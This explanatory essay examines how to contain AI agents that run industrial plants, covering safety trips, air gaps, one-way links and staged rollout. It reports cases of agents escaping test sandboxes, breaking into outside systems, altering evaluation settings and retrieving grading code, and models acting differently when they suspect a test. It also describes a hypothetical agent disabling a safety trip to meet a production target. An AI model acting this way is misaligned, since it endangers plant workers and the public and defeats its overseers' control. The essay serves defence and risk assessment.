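This is a large improvement, but a low rate can still add up. If an agent met 100 such openings and had a 3.1% chance of taking each one, it would have a 96% chance of taking at least one. A well-built plant should offer far fewer openings than a sandbox weakened for a test. But Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested than other recent Claude models did, which makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

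Rates in ordinary use are much lower. When Anthropic monitored an intermediate version, Mythos 5.1, it found unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01% of completions (single outputs from the model), and these were aimed at finishing the user's task. At a rate of 0.01%, an agent producing one completion every five minutes would take such an action about once in five weeks, and an agent producing one every second would do so about nine times a day.

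In July 2026, during cybersecurity tests with some safeguards turned off, OpenAI's agents got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. They also ran commands on OpenAI's own research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. OpenAI describes the agents' actions as an unintended by-product of trying to solve the tests.

OpenAI took weeks to recognise the problem. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the main part of the attack began on 8 July, and OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its own agents were responsible. A plant controller that acts every five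 minutes would send 3,456 commands in those 12 days. OpenAI now plans to alert staff within 30 minutes, during which the same controller would send six commands, and to pause the work automatically if the problem remains unresolved.

CyberScoop also quotes OpenAI's finding that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than 100-fold when it runs with the software and instructions ChatGPT uses in production. Results from tests without safeguards may therefore greatly overstate the risk in normal use. But a plant operator who connects the same model to different software cannot count on the same reduction.

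The consultancy Booz Allen tested what AI models could do to industrial equipment. Its laboratory in Virginia reproduced a factory network with hundreds of devices, including real controllers, a motor drive and a robotic arm. Pogorelec (2026), in *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set*, reports that the models achieved all eight attack objectives, although the testers had told them only the network's boundaries. In one run, a model reached the control zone from the network's perimeter in just over 16 minutes. The models stopped for human approval before any physical action, and in the last test one of them moved the arm.

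In Booz Allen's tests, one model found a gateway with live connections to 14 industrial devices. It identified that it could send them real commands while showing false information on the operators' screens, which is how Stuxnet hid its sabotage. Booz Allen had instructed the models to attack, so the tests show what they can do but not how often they would attack unprompted.

None of these results comes from agents operating real infrastructure. A useful measurement would record how often an agent with an ordinary operating task tries to get around a limit, how often it succeeds, and how many chances it had.

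### How a reckless agent and an attacker approach a trip

Suppose a temperature trip stops a production line three times in one morning. A reckless agent with a production target may treat the trip as an obstacle to its task, like a full disk or a missing file, and look for a way to stop it from acting. An attacker wants the damage the trip prevents, and might disable the trip months in advance and wait for the worst moment.

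The reckless agent may disable the trip at just as bad a time, though without deliberately choosing the moment. It has a reason to disable the trip only when the trip is interrupting its work, which happens when the plant is already close to its limit.

Operators can weaken that reason by giving the agent an acceptable way to stop. For example, the agent could report the trip, hand control to the fallback and lose no reward for the missed production. That may not be enough, because Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the summer's incidents partly to both motivated reasoning and "willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task". An agent that reasons this way may convince itself that a particular trip is a false alarm. Changing the agent's rewards also won't deter an outsider who has taken control of it.

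### Does separation survive a more capable agent?

The case for strong separation is that it blocks access to the trip regardless of motive. If nothing connects the agent's computer to the trip, neither a reckless agent nor an attacker who has taken over the agent can switch the trip off. The Triton attackers could reach the safety controllers only because the controllers were connected to a network.

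The objection is that separation protects less against a more capable agent, which finds flaws that people have missed, combines small weaknesses and writes more persuasive requests to staff. Suppose three software barriers each have a 10% chance of letting an agent through. If those chances are independent, the agent gets past all three once in 1,000 attempts. If a more capable agent has a 50% chance at each, it gets through once in eight, and a fourth barrier of the same kind would only halve that rate. Greater skill acts like a common cause of failure because it weakens all the barriers together.

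The evidence supports this objection for software barriers. OpenAI's agents used a previously unknown flaw to escape their sandbox. In Booz Allen's laboratory, firewalls and network segmentation slowed the models or flagged their activity, but the models often found another route.

An agent sometimes needs no skill to get outside its intended limits. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained access to other organisations' real systems during tests that were supposed to be simulations without internet access. A misconfiguration had connected the tests to the internet. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four cases because it overlooked a set of tests that were also online. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no further cases of similar or worse severity.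 An offline setting is therefore weaker evidence of separation than an unplugged cable.

No agent crossed an air gap in any of these incidents. Companies are more likely to close such gaps themselves, for business reasons. *Critical Infrastructure Under Attack* (Capra, Forbes and colleagues, 2026) describes isolation as the main security model for industrial systems for decades, but says it is now eroding. *Agentic AI in OT* (Krans and Idzikowski, 2026) argues that advanced agentic control will rely on bringing office and industrial technology together. Projects that introduce agents may therefore remove the separation that would contain them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that remote monitoring and operation had already given attackers new ways into infrastructure.

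Separation can still hold against a capable agent if it depends on physical facts that the agent's skill does not change, and if the people on site do not undo it.

### Testing the countermeasures

*Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that US agencies led by CISA and the National Security Agency published voluntary guidance in October 2026 on strengthening the sandboxes used to test AI models. Plants similarly need to test how well they separate an AI agent from their other systems. Testers should assume that the agent fully controls its own computer, then find out what it can change from there.

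*Separate hardware* keeps the limits and the trip on machines that the agent does not use. It fails if one administrator's account or one gateway can reach both the agent's machines and the safety equipment, as in Booz Allen's laboratory. Testers should therefore count the routes to the safety equipment instead of counting machines.

*One-way data links* can use an optical fibre with a transmitter only at the plant's end and a receiver only at the other. This suits an agent that only gives advice, because it can read the plant's data but send nothing back. An agent that controls equipment needs a route into the plant. Designers can restrict that route to a short message of fixed length, such as 12 setpoints, which a separate device checks before passing on. The agent can still cause harm with setpoints that are within the limits, and staff may reopen a wider route by carrying in software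 updates on a memory stick.

*Physical keys* prevent changes to settings unless a person is present. If staff turn the key for one hour a month, the settings are open to change for about 0.14% of the time, but if they leave it turned for convenience, the protection disappears. A key controls only when settings can change. An engineer might turn it to load a settings file the agent wrote, so someone has to compare the file with the approved limits first. In one of Booz Allen's runs, a local setting blocked a remote command to start a motor, which is encouraging but only one case.

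*Independent sensors* can expose false readings if they share neither wiring nor a gateway with the sensors they check. Small falsifications can still go undetected. Suppose two pressure gauges are each accurate to 0.2 bar, and an alarm sounds when they differ by more than 0.5 bar. If the independent gauge reads 0.2 bar low, someone who controls the other gauge could make it read 0.7 bar below the true pressure without setting off the alarm. A trip that relies on the vulnerable gauge should therefore act at least 0.7 bar below the pressure that would cause damage.

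*Staged authority* gives an agent more control as it builds a record. With 200 sites, operators might begin with four, which limits a simultaneous step to 20 MW. If the agent makes a decision at each of those four sites every five minutes, it makes 34,560 decisions in 30 days. If none of them fails, the rule of three supports only the conclusion that the failure rate is probably below one in 11,520. At all 200 sites, the agent would make 57,600 decisions a day, so there could still be up to five failures a day.

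Staged rollout mainly catches frequent mistakes, and an agent that suspects it is being tested may behave better during the trial. Operators should keep the aggregate limit and the separate trip at every stage. When they install a new model, they should return to four sites, because the old record comes from a different controller.
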